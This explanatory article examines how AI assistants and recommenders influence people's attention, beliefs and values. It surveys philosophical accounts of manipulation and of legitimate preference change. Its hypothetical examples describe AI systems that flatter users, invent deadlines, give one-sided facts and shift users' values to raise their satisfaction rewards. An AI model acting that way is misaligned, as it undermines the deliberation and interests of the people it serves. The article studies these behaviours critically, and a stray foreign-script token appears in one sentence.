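# Manipulation-free deliberation: detecting and limiting AI influence on human preferences

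## Influence, preferences and deliberation

Artificial-intelligence systems affect what people notice, believe and want. Influence means any such effect, good or bad, including effects on what people do. Deliberation means forming a view or making a choice by weighing reasons, alone or with others. Researchers in philosophy, psychology and machine learning mainly ask which kinds of influence leave deliberation intact. They also study how to detect and limit the kinds that don't.

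Large language models and chatbots come up most often. A large language model is an AI model that developers train on very large amounts of text until it can write, translate, summarise and answer questions. They then refine it, partly by having people judge its outputs and training it towards the ones those people prefer. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT combine these models with a chat window and other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, reports that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, up from 200 million a year earlier.

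A recommender system selects and orders content such as videos, posts and products for each user, mostly based on the user's past behaviour. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) note in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that commercial recommenders are optimised for behaviour such as clicks, purchases and time on the platform. Many platforms once also used users' ratings, but largely stopped because ratings predicted behaviour less well than past behaviour did.

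### Dana's question

Suppose Dana is offered a job in another city. It pays more than her current job but would take her away from her friends and parents. She asks an AI assistant, a chatbot built on a large language model, whether to accept.

The assistant can give her facts about rents, taxes and the new employer, and choose which ones come first. It can flatter her by telling her that her talent is wasted where she is. If she consults it every week for a year, it may also change what she wants from work, so that she comes to care a good deal about status, which used to matter little to her.

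These influences affect different things. An answer that opens with the salary and leaves the distance from her parents to the last line affects Dana's attention. A figure for the average rent affects her beliefs. The slow change in how much she cares about status is a change in her values. Flattery can affect all three, since it may draw her attention to the prestige of the post, give her a false idea of her prospects and, with repetition, make her need admiration.

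Influence on values is the hardest kind to judge, largely because we have fairly usable standards for belief and attention but nothing comparable for values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites the philosopher Robert Noggle's proposal that a belief falls short of its ideal if it is false, and attention falls short if it is focused on something less relevant to the choice at hand. Dana can check a rent figure against the listings, but she has no similar way to check how much she ought to care about status.

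In this literature, a preference is a person's ranking of options, including the values behind the ranking. The ranking can change while the values stay the same. For example, Dana may prefer a job offer in another city to her current job because it pays more. If she learns that rent there would use up the whole pay rise, she may reverse her ranking without any change in her values. A changed choice is therefore weak evidence of changed values, and researchers who record only the choice cannot tell whether the values changed or only the ranking.

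Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, keep them apart formally. They describe an interaction at time $t$ by the state of the world $x_t$, the person's preferences $\theta_t$, the person's beliefs $b_t$, the system's action $a_t$ and the interaction structure $m_t$, meaning the way the product presents information, frames options and asks for input. The next state then follows a probability distribution that depends on all five:

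$$P(\theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}, x_{t+1} \mid a_t, m_t, \theta_t, b_t, x_t)$$

Next week's circumstances, wants and beliefs all depend on this week's, on what the assistant does ($a_t$) and on how the product is built ($m_t$). Attention has no symbol of its own, and $m_t$ is probably the nearest thing to it. Separating $a_t$ from $m_t$ distinguishes the influence of the assistant's behavior, which training produces, from that of the product's design, which designers and institutions choose.

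Other researchers use different categories. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) groups preferences, beliefs and emotions into one "cognitive state", because any of them can change how a person evaluates an outcome. The division into attention, beliefs and values is a tool for analysis, and a system trained to affect people doesn't have to represent people in those terms.

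Preferences also have layers. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, longer commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Dana may want to avoid the misery of packing, aim to save for a flat, think of herself as a daughter who lives near her parents, and value security above most things. These layers can conflict. She may also have a meta-preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have or how they should change. For example, she might wish she cared less about status. Franklin and colleagues argue that any ethics of preference change needs to take meta-preferences into account, but add that a weak one should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

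The layers can also change with how options are described and with the act of choosing. In a classic experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people liked a medical treatment better when they heard how many patients survive than when they heard how many die, although the numbers were equivalent. After a choice, people tend to value the option they took more and the one they rejected less, and Kanwal and Tran report that this happens most when the initial preference was weak or uncertain. Dana is asking for advice because she is unsure, which probably makes her easier to influence than someone who has already decided. The same is likely true of many people who bring a hard decision to a chatbot.

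### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Persuasion is influence that aims to change a belief, attitude or action through communication. Bengio and colleagues count emotional appeals and appeals to authority as persuasion, along with argument, while Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves the word for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. This narrower idea is called rational persuasion. The assistant persuades Dana rationally if it sets out the rents and the pension terms, shows where the figures come from and leaves her free to find them unconvincing.

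Manipulation is influence that works by subverting a person's deliberation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes it as often covert, hiding the influencer's intentions or using emotional and cognitive weaknesses to get past scrutiny. Philosophers disagree over whether concealment, trickery or pressure is essential to it. On most accounts, an assistant would probably be manipulating Dana if it kept returning to her fear of falling behind her old classmates so that she signed before thinking about her parents.

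A deceiver tries to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false, and can do this without saying anything false. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of keeping a person off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes. An assistant could deceive Dana in the same way by listing accurate reports of layoffs at the new employer without mentioning that they all date from one bad year long ago.

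Coercion leaves a person with only one acceptable option. It relies on their reasoning and leaves it intact. If Dana's current boss threatened to ruin her references unless she stayed, she could reason perfectly well and decide to stay.

A nudge is a subtle, non-coercive influence that someone builds into a decision to get people to choose better. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler introduced the term. A standard example is placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. For Dana, a nudge might be an assistant that opens with the pension comparison because people tend to neglect pensions. Scholars still disagree about whether and when nudges are manipulative.

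How much an influence changes a decision does not determine whether it is manipulative. An accurate rent figure could reverse Dana's decision without impairing her deliberation, while a little flattery could be manipulative even if it swayed her only slightly.

These categories originally described dealings between people, who have intentions. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the question of how to evaluate influence that misleads someone when no identifiable human intention explains it. For example, Dana's assistant may flatter her even though nobody at the company that built it wanted her to move or thought about her job.

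### Why "no influence" is not an available standard

An assistant cannot answer Dana without influencing her, so it would be impractical to require that it have no influence. There are hundreds of true things to say about a city, and a four-paragraph answer can include only a handful of them, in some order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a surgeon, who must describe an operation by its survival rate or its fatality rate, and must put one first if she gives both. There is some evidence that patients more often choose an operation when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% fatality rate. Refusing to answer doesn't solve the problem, because Dana will then decide based on whatever other information she has.

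Influence is also often the purpose of the exchange. Carroll and colleagues mention a system that picks the order of maths exercises for students, which is meant to change what students believe. They argue against proposals to class all intentional influence by an AI system as manipulative, on the grounds that almost any system in contact with people will influence them, and that people can meaningfully consent to influence, as when someone asks a recommender to get them to learn more maths.

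Deliberately choosing a framing can be manipulative even when some framing is unavoidable, although some defenders of nudges argue otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a subway car so crowded that passengers are bound to bump into each other. He uses the crush to shove a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. He could have avoided that shove, even though some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, Dana's assistant has to put something first, but it still matters whether it leads with the salary because she asked about pay or because the new employer is paying for the placement.

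### Measuring an effect

Because there is no neutral point, researchers measure influence against a baseline, the situation without the influence in question. Choosing a baseline is hard. For a recommender system, Carroll and colleagues list several possibilities, including a random feed, a feed with the newest posts first, a competitor's recommender, or no platform at all. Comparing people with their earlier selves doesn't work, because people change anyway, often for the better, as when a news feed keeps someone informed. For Dana, the baseline might be an evening with a search engine or a talk with a friend who wants her to stay.

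The choice of comparison can reverse the impression a result gives. A table compiled by Bengio and colleagues includes an experiment with 8,221 participants in which AI-written political propaganda raised agreement by 21.2 percentage points, while real covert propaganda written by humans raised it by 23. The AI result looks alarming only without the human comparison.

The standard way to measure influence is a randomised experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people to a group exposed to the influence or to a control group that is not. In a large sample, random assignment makes the groups similar on average at the start, so a later difference between them is evidence of the influence's effect. Simon describes a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute and others in which more than 42,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. Their attitudes moved by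 around 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group.

A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. If 40% of a control group would take a job like Dana's and 50% of people who talked to an assistant would, the effect is 10 percentage points, even though the second share is a quarter larger than the first. A 10-point shift in the average on an attitude scale is a different measure, and it could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot.

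Researchers often convert effects into standard deviations to compare studies that use different scales. The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. If it were 25 points on a 0–100 scale, a 10-point shift would be 0.4 standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, that shift would move someone from the middle of the group to above about 66% of it.

All of these are averages over groups. No experiment can show what Dana herself would have decided without the assistant, because there is no identical person to compare her with. A short experiment is also a poor guide to the effects of a year of weekly conversations, and Bengio and colleagues find little research that follows heavy chatbot users over long periods.

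### Satisfied users and well-served users

Another option is to ask Dana whether she is happy with the assistant. AI developers do something like this on a very large scale, and it leads to the subject's central difficulty.

In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions, receives a number called a reward after each, and adjusts its way of acting, its policy, so as to collect more. Formally, the aim is a policy $\pi$ that makes the expected total reward over $H$ steps as large as possible:

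$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the environment, $a_t$ is the action and $R$ is the rule that assigns the reward. When the aim is to serve people, the reward is a proxy for their preferences, based on evidence such as a click, a rating or a judgement that one answer is better than another. Carroll and colleagues point out that existing methods treat $R$ as fixed, even though the people giving these evaluations change. They therefore write $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the person's cognitive state when they judge. If the system's actions can alter $\theta$, it can increase its total reward by changing what the person likes, as well as by doing more of what they already like.

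In their example, a woman called Alice is worried about her health and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her. Alice ends up eating badly but feels no guilt and is truly satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the request.

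Over the year, the assistant might help Dana find out that the new job suits what she has always wanted, or it might gradually teach her to want what the job offers. Either way, she takes the job and gives the assistant nine out of ten. Her rating is honest in both cases, but it doesn't show whether the assistant有助 served her existing preferences or changed them. Kanwal and Tran therefore hold that satisfying expressed preferences is not enough to define alignment, the goal of making AI systems act as people want.

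Watching what Dana does is no better than asking her. Her behaviour and preferences influence each other, so her clicks partly reflect the effects of earlier recommendations. Franklin and colleagues also cite a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that observation alone cannot reveal both what someone prefers and how rational they are, unless the observer adds assumptions about how people ought to reason. If Dana accepts the job a day after a burst of flattery, her behaviour doesn't show whether she wanted it and chose well or didn't want it and chose badly.

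Satisfaction is still useful evidence. If Dana hated her new life, that would be a strong sign that something had gone wrong. A change in her values is not a harm in itself, since people change through work, friendship and moving to new cities, and many are glad of it later. Franklin and colleagues therefore distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from preference manipulation. Classifying Dana's case would require knowing what she wanted before the year began and how the assistant changed it, and a satisfaction score out of ten doesn't show either.

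## What makes an influence manipulative

Whether the assistant manipulated Dana depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers have several rival definitions. They mostly test a definition by looking for clear cases of manipulation that it excludes or cases of innocent influence that it includes. In their survey of the field, *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) caution that the verdicts on these cases come largely from philosophers in rich Western countries, and that people elsewhere might not share them.

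Defining manipulation is separate from saying when it is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers define manipulation as wrong, in the way that murder is defined as wrongful killing. If "manipulative" meant "wrongful", calling a website manipulative would not explain what is wrong with it.

### Bypassing reason

On the simplest account, manipulation bypasses a person's capacities for reasoning. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes these as the capacities to revise beliefs logically, to weigh options against one's values, and to act on one's judgement of what one has most reason to do. An influence bypasses them if they play no part in what the person then does. The best example is a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele. A dean wants a lecturer called Beth to work harder, so he hires psychologists who brainwash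 her, replacing the values that held her back with more industrious ones.

Everyday manipulation rarely bypasses reasoning in this way. Gorin's counterexample is a presidential candidate, privately sceptical about God, who quotes Scripture to win religious voters. His plan works only because the voters can infer that he is like them. Dana's assistant also influences her only through text that she reads and thinks about, so a strict bypassing account would count almost none of its influence as manipulative.

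A looser version, which counts any non-rational influence as bypassing, is too broad. Graphic pictures of what smoking does may tell a smoker nothing new, and one smart outfit at an interview is poor evidence of what someone is like day to day, but few people would call either manipulative. We could exclude these cases by counting some emotional appeals as rational, but then we would need to know which ones, and as the encyclopedia points out, that is close to the question we started with.

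### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. This fits framing effects, which work best on people who don't notice them, and gaslighting, which means making people doubt their own judgement so that they rely on someone else's. It also explains why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy, a person's capacity to govern their own life, since people can't reflect critically on an influence they haven't noticed.

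Guilt trips and nagging are a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden, because they are done openly. A parent whose teenager keeps asking for a new phone knows what the teenager is doing. Some philosophers have replied that only the influencer's intention has to be secret, but the teenager's intention isn't secret either. Jongepier and Klenk add that people complain about manipulative advertising even when they recognize the tactic, as with advertisements for camping gear just after an outdoor documentary. If manipulation were hidden by definition, these complaints would rest on a conceptual mistake.

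Defenders of the view that manipulation is hidden influence can reply that open pressure is really mild coercion, or that a manipulator only has to try to hide the influence. They can also distinguish knowing about manipulation in general from noticing it as it happens. Someone may know that Facebook manipulates its users and lose sight of this while scrolling. Something similar probably happens with chatbots. A user may be well aware that assistants flatter people and still take a particular compliment at face value.

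### Interfering with the response to reasons

Manipulators may let people reason but make them reason badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Massimo Renzo's view that manipulation means intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. Victims then fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. On this view, the manipulator depends on the victim's ability to reason and exploits it.

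In one of Gorin's cases, Ms Jackson, who is ninety and very ill, wants a scarce treatment for a minor ailment. Her doctor has already decided not to provide it but doesn't want to upset her. He tells her that 10% of patients who have the treatment don't survive, rather than that 90% do, and she "refuses" it. The figure is true, and he doesn't stir up strong emotion. But given how much she values any chance of better health, the wording leads her away from what she would otherwise have chosen.

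It is harder to say which reasons count. Gorin imagines a man, Jacques, who believes that life is pointless without God. A cousin who stands to inherit from Jacques gives him the best available arguments for atheism, and Jacques kills himself. Nothing interfered with Jacques's reasoning if we judge it by his own beliefs, but the cousin exploited a terrible mistake if we judge it by the reasons there actually are. Anyone giving an account of this kind has to choose between those standards and several others that the encyclopedia notes, including moral and prudential ones.

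Gorin also describes manipulation in which the victims reason well by either standard. In one example, someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months and prepares for it by giving you sound arguments and sensible advice, but has to leave the country before telling it. In another, a presidential candidate who cares only about greenhouse gases argues persuasively for whatever other policies are popular. Once elected, she brings in climate measures that most of her voters oppose. Gorin thinks she manipulated the voters even if the popular policies were the right ones. He concludes that good reasons can be used to manipulate people, because a manipulator cares whether a reason works rather than whether it is good.

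In later work that the encyclopedia quotes, Gorin therefore places the fault in the influence itself, which deliberately fails to track reasons even if the victim remains rational. For AI systems, this means that checking each statement for accuracy is not enough. An assistant could give Dana excellent advice about small things for months and then, when she asks about the job, exploit the trust that advice had earned.

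### Trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry and is a party to the dispute, proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. These ideals include having true beliefs, paying attention to what is relevant, and feeling emotions that fit the situation. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago makes Othello falsely believe that his wife is unfaithful and feel jealousy that the facts don't warrant. Anne Barnhill's version adds that the result is typically, or probably, against the victim's interests.

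Supporters of this trickery account disagree about whose ideals matter. In 1996, Noggle held that the influencer's own ideals do, just as whether someone is lying depends on what he believes to be true. On that version, someone who frightens Dana about a flood he sincerely believes is about to hit her new city is not manipulating her, though he might be on a version that uses objective standards.

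Nagging and emotional blackmail can work without any error. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a husband who cooks horribly and tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats his food. If she believes him, she has a good reason to eat. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King discuss a patient who takes a drug because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. The medical reasons haven't convinced him, but nobody has forced him. The book classifies such cases as manipulation, which it places between rational persuasion and coercion.

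Defining manipulation as pressure is also incomplete, because misdirection can work without pressure. Most of the philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one way to manipulate people. In Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition, manipulators either use deception or play on a supposed weakness, and he counts pressure as a way of playing on weakness. This disjunctive definition covers both misdirection and pressure, but it doesn't explain what they have in common, so it offers little help with a new tactic that resembles neither.

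Noggle has more recently proposed that tricks and pressure both work by inducing mistakes. Tricks produce a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure gets people to act against their better judgement. This is plausible for a parent who gives in about the phone, but it seems less plausible for the wife in Klenk's example, who might sensibly judge that a bad lunch is better than an injured husband.

Some philosophers doubt that any definition will work. Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and a lack of transparency, that an act can have to varying degrees. Cass Sunstein settles for a working formula, which *Defining Manipulation* (2025) gives as influence that doesn't respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Barnhill suggests that, for practical purposes, we identify the feature of an influence that prompted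 the complaint and ask whether that feature is objectionable. Her approach is probably the easiest to apply to AI systems, because researchers can agree that an assistant invented a deadline without agreeing on a theory of manipulation.

### When nobody intended it

Most of these definitions refer to what the manipulator intends. Marcia Baron illustrates why by pointing out that it sounds odd to apologise for manipulating someone and say you didn't realise you were doing it. Jongepier and Klenk distinguish two ways intention might be required. Manipulators may only need to be capable of forming intentions, or they may need a particular intention, such as making the victim believe something false.

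Requiring a particular intention seems too strong even for people. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem designed to make them feel guilty, but Joan doesn't consciously plan this. Baron herself thinks it is enough that a person aims to get their way and is reckless about how they do it.

Software may not be capable of intentions. The encyclopedia describes a hypothetical algorithm that tests notifications and layouts and keeps those that increase purchases or time on the platform. It could end up with a design that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. Some philosophers would call this manipulation only in a looser sense, and others would blame the designers for taking too little care. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* starts instead from non-accidental influence, a category meant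 to include recommender systems and generative AI. The algorithm's influence fits this category because the algorithm kept the layout for its effect on users.

Carroll and colleagues, in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, don't settle on a definition. They examine four dimensions that one might include.

**Incentives.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. In a causal diagram, a path then runs from the system's action to its reward through the person:

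$$\text{action} \rightarrow \text{person's beliefs or preferences} \rightarrow \text{reward}$$

A system with an incentive to manipulate people may never learn to act on it, so the incentive is not sufficient for manipulation. It isn't strictly necessary either, because an untrained system with random settings could manipulate someone by chance.

Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This definition makes no claim about the system's consciousness or moral status. They report a test by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner that counts an action as intended if the system performed it, had an alternative, and expected no alternative to do better. The test requires knowing the system's goals and its model of the world, which researchers can't directly observe in a language model. They might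 instead change how the system's actions affect a person and see whether it adapts to keep its influence.

Leaving out intent also creates a problem, because a definition based only on the other three dimensions would count some accidents as manipulation. During training, a system may try actions more or less at random, and one of them might happen to be covert, harmful and well rewarded.

**Covertness** is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is likely to be a prerequisite for manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about an influence and agrees to it is being persuaded, while someone who knows and doesn't agree is being coerced. Nagging is hard to fit into this account, because a nagged parent knows about the influence but can still refuse. Covertness is difficult to measure, because users may misunderstand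 how a system works, and asking them whether it changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes.

**Harm.** Including harm in the definition of manipulation matches the word's usual negative sense, but requires judging which changes in a person are bad. It also excludes manipulation that benefits its target, unless the manipulation itself counts as a harm.

### Klenk's careless manipulator

Klenk asks less of the influencer than most of these accounts do. A persuader chooses a way of influencing people because it shows them their reasons. A manipulator chooses whatever works, which may happen to include good reasons. Klenk states two conditions, and an influence is manipulative if it violates either:

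- If the method had not revealed reasons to the person, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
- If the influencer chose the method, it would reveal reasons to the person.

A method reveals reasons if it makes someone more likely to act on them because she recognises them. An image or a display of emotion can do this as well as an argument can.

The first condition covers the nagging teenager, the husband with his threats, and Gorin's climate candidate, who would have argued for quite different policies if those had been popular. The purpose of the second is less clear. Klenk introduces it with a case in which Mr Spock, the hyper-logical *Star Trek* character, can be influenced only by written proofs. Klenk thinks it should still be possible to manipulate him, but a proof reveals reasons and so meets the second condition as well. Taken literally, that condition would also make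 manipulators of honest teachers whose explanations merely confuse the class.

Klenk has since replaced the term "carelessness" with "indifference." He explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "carelessness" made people think of someone lazy, whereas many manipulators plan with great care.

The account suits AI systems fairly well because it concerns what would have happened in other circumstances, which researchers can sometimes test. Suppose the assistant tells Dana that the new employer is growing fast. Researchers could alter the records the assistant reads to show the employer shrinking, then ask again. If it drops the subject and says something else positive about the job, that is some evidence that it chooses its remarks for their effect. Jongepier and Klenk leave open whether something that can't care about reasons can count as careless. If not, we can still ask whether its developers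 were careless.

One objection is that this account makes nearly everyone a manipulator, including parents who get toddlers into their coats without laying out the reasons and lovers who charm each other. Klenk accepts that these can be cases of manipulation but denies that they are therefore wrong. In his view, manipulation is wrong where the norms of the setting call for persuasion, as they increasingly do as a child grows up. Cohen defends a related position in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*. He argues that no wrong-making feature, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation. He concludes that manipulation is not even pro tanto wrong, meaning that there isn't always a moral reason against it, even one that could be outweighed.

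The reply is consistent, but it makes "manipulative" less useful as a criticism. Anyone who counted an assistant's manipulative messages by Klenk's standard would still have to argue that those messages were objectionable. That argument is short in Dana's case, because she asked for advice, but it would be longer for a chatbot that someone uses for banter.

### Five things the assistant might do

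The table applies the accounts to five ways the assistant might push Dana towards accepting the job. It shows what each account would imply if the assistant acted as a person with that aim would. It does not address whether the assistant can have intentions.

| What the assistant does | Hidden influence | Interference with reasons | Trickery | Pressure | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives true but one-sided facts | Yes, if she can't easily spot the gap | Yes | Yes, it misdirects her attention | No | Yes, if it picks them for effect |
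| Invents a deadline | Yes, she sees the urgency but not the lie | Yes | Yes, it creates a false belief | Yes, waiting seems costly | Yes |
| Flatters her | Only if she doesn't notice | If it distorts how she weighs the job | If the praise is false or excessive | Only if she feels obliged to live up to it | Yes, unless the praise is there to inform her |
| Vividly describes a real risk of staying | Usually not | Only if her fear outruns the risk | Only if her fear outruns the risk | No | Not if the detail is there to help her grasp the risk |
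| Puts accepting first | Yes, if the order sways her unnoticed | If the order decides the matter | Disputed | No | Yes, if it picks the order for effect |

The invented deadline is manipulative on all five accounts. The table leaves out strict bypassing because none of these tactics would be manipulative on that account. On a disjunctive account, a tactic is manipulative if it is manipulative on either the trickery or the pressure account.

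The accounts disagree most about whether putting one option first is manipulative. In the standard example, a cafeteria manager puts healthy food at eye level. Klenk argues that the trickery account doesn't apply here, because the manager wants people to eat salad and has no wish to give them a faulty belief or emotion. According to Klenk, Noggle holds that manipulative nudges of this kind fail to draw attention to true and relevant facts. By that standard, the order of options in an answer could be a trick if it kept Dana from thinking about her parents.

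The vivid warning is the most defensible of these influences. If Dana's current employer is about to cut staff, some fear is warranted, and a description of what happened to the last team might inform her better than a dry sentence about restructuring.

Someone who had the transcript and knew the facts could identify the invented deadline. But a compliment or the order of two options may look the same whether the assistant chose it to inform Dana or to sway her, so software that scans messages for manipulative cues cannot always distinguish the two.

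### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

"Harm" here can mean process harm, which is damage to the way a person reaches a decision, or outcome harm, which is being worse off as a result. Susser and colleagues make a similar distinction, saying that online manipulation can damage people's economic interests but that its deeper harm is to their autonomy. In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) gives two corresponding reasons why manipulation is wrong. The Kantian reason is that it deprives people of agency and insults their dignity, and the welfarist reason, which concerns how well people's lives go, is that it displaces the choices of those whose lives are at stake.

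Either harm can occur without the other. Flattery might lead Dana to take a job she comes to love, and an honest comparison might lead her to join a firm that collapses a month later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, until a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. She is probably better off, and the friend may have done the right thing overall, but it would have been better to find another way. This suggests that manipulation can be objectionable without making anyone worse off.

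Philosophers also dispute process harm. Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, so manipulation doesn't take away their autonomy. One response is that false beliefs leave people less able to achieve ends they chose for themselves. Neither kind of harm easily accounts for Gorin's would-be liar, whose victim received two months of good advice and lost nothing.

Researchers need a baseline to show that an influence caused a harmful outcome. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying this definition requires a view of what "better off" means, and people will contest that view, especially when the change is political. A bad outcome is also weak evidence of manipulation. Sarah Skwire criticised the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller for calling sales practices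 manipulative because buyers made choices the economists thought irrational. She thought this showed contempt for the decisions of people poorer than Akerlof and Shiller.

Researchers who study AI influence measure different things depending on which harm concerns them. A researcher concerned with threats to the process might count invented deadlines in an assistant's messages, while one concerned with outcomes might ask users a year later about debts and regrets. An experiment that records only how many more people accept a job like Dana's doesn't measure either harm.

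## When a change in someone's values is legitimate

If a year of conversations leaves Dana caring more about status, she can't check that change against the facts as she could a rent figure. Philosophers and AI researchers have therefore proposed other tests of whether a change in someone's values is legitimate. Most depend on the person's approval, but they differ on whether she must approve before the change, after it, once she knows how it happened, or after thinking about it under ideal conditions.

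### The earlier self and the later self

One test is whether Dana would have approved of the change before it happened. This test works well for Bob, an example from Carroll and colleagues. Bob's AI system can turn him into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. The original Bob wants the system never to show him any, even if he becomes a believer, but once he believes them he wants it to keep showing them, even if he later stops believing. The test rightly rules out the change, because the original Bob would not have approved of it.

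But judging a change by the person's earlier values can rule out improvements. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. If the chatbot optimises for what he values at that point, it will encourage those patterns, although he would eventually have questioned them. Judging by earlier values can also permit a change that turns out badly. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life.

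The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a more general reason for doubt in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. Some experiences teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. Her examples include having a child and the hypothetical case of becoming a vampire. A woman who has never had a child can't know what it will be like to love hers, and having one may change how much she values everything else. If she judges life as a parent beforehand, she is judging something she doesn't yet understand, using values she may not keep.

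Asking the later self instead doesn't solve the problem. A new vampire may be delighted with his life partly because becoming a vampire changed what delights him. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described adaptive preferences, wants that people unconsciously adjust to fit what they can get. The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and sincerely decides that they are sour. Similarly, if the assistant never mentioned jobs near Dana's parents, she might come to feel that she had never wanted one, and she would truthfully say that she was content.

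This is a serious problem for people who have lived with poverty or discrimination for so long that they no longer want what others denied them. It affects both tests, because someone who has learned to expect little may report being satisfied and may also reject in advance a change that would lead her to expect more.

Approval before or after the change therefore isn't enough to show whether it is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues note that we can keep the mathematical structure of Bob's case and change the story so that the influence seems desirable. Suppose the system gets Bob to practise the piano. He hates the idea beforehand and wouldn't give it up afterwards. His earlier and later selves disagree exactly as they did about conspiracy theories, yet most people would judge the two cases differently. One reason is that the piano is a better thing to end up caring about, but how the system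 changed his mind probably matters too.

### Learning how the change happened

The philosopher John Christman proposed a historical account of autonomy, which makes the origin of a desire part of what makes it a person's own. Mele, in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out Christman's original conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

- she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention;
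- her lack of resistance wasn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection;
- her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

The endorsement test applies a similar idea to AI systems. A change in a person passes the test if she would approve of it after learning how it came about. Dana might read the year's transcripts and find that she had raised the subject of status herself, after a friend's promotion, and the assistant had helped her work out why it bothered her. Or she might find that the assistant had praised her ambition whenever her ratings fell. She could reasonably accept the same change in her values in the first case and reject it in the second.

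Beth, the lecturer whose dean had her brainwashed, passes the later-self test because she approves of her new industriousness. But she fails Christman's conditions because brainwashing inhibits reflection. The fox would probably fail the endorsement test too, if he could see that he decided the grapes were sour just after his last jump.

The condition about resistance counts against some good changes, since many people resisted piano lessons or therapy and were later glad of them. Christman revised his account in his 2009 book *The Politics of Persons*. The revised account mainly requires that a person can reflect on a trait without feeling alienated from it, which means roughly that she can make it part of an acceptable story of her life. She doesn't need to be able to give up the trait or to have had many other ways of life open to her. This fits Dana's loyalty to her parents, which she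 never chose and couldn't easily drop. But people can make a great many traits part of an acceptable story, especially with help from a fluent AI assistant.

### Meta-preferences and permissible change

Another possible test is whether the change agrees with the person's meta-preferences. Franklin and colleagues give the example of people who have sexist or racist instincts and wish they didn't. They would already want a change that weakened those instincts, even if the instincts were strong.

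Franklin and colleagues add "preference-change preferences", which are preferences about how one's preferences form. Dana might want to care less about status and still object if the assistant shamed her into it. They argue that how a change came about matters even when the change agrees with the person's meta-preferences.

They use this idea to distinguish preference change, permissible preference change and preference manipulation, which they don't define formally but roughly delimit in their discussion. Preference change is the broadest category and can result from people's surroundings, abilities or own behaviour, as when someone starts running because a track opened nearby and comes to enjoy it. A change is more likely to be permissible if the method isn't manipulative, is meant to serve the person's interests and helps her towards her own goals. Manipulation includes inducing an addiction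 and using subliminal techniques. Citing the philosopher Ben Colburn, they explain that such techniques interfere with autonomy because people unaware of the process can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preference. Learning and deliberately working on one's own character, by contrast, are acceptable.

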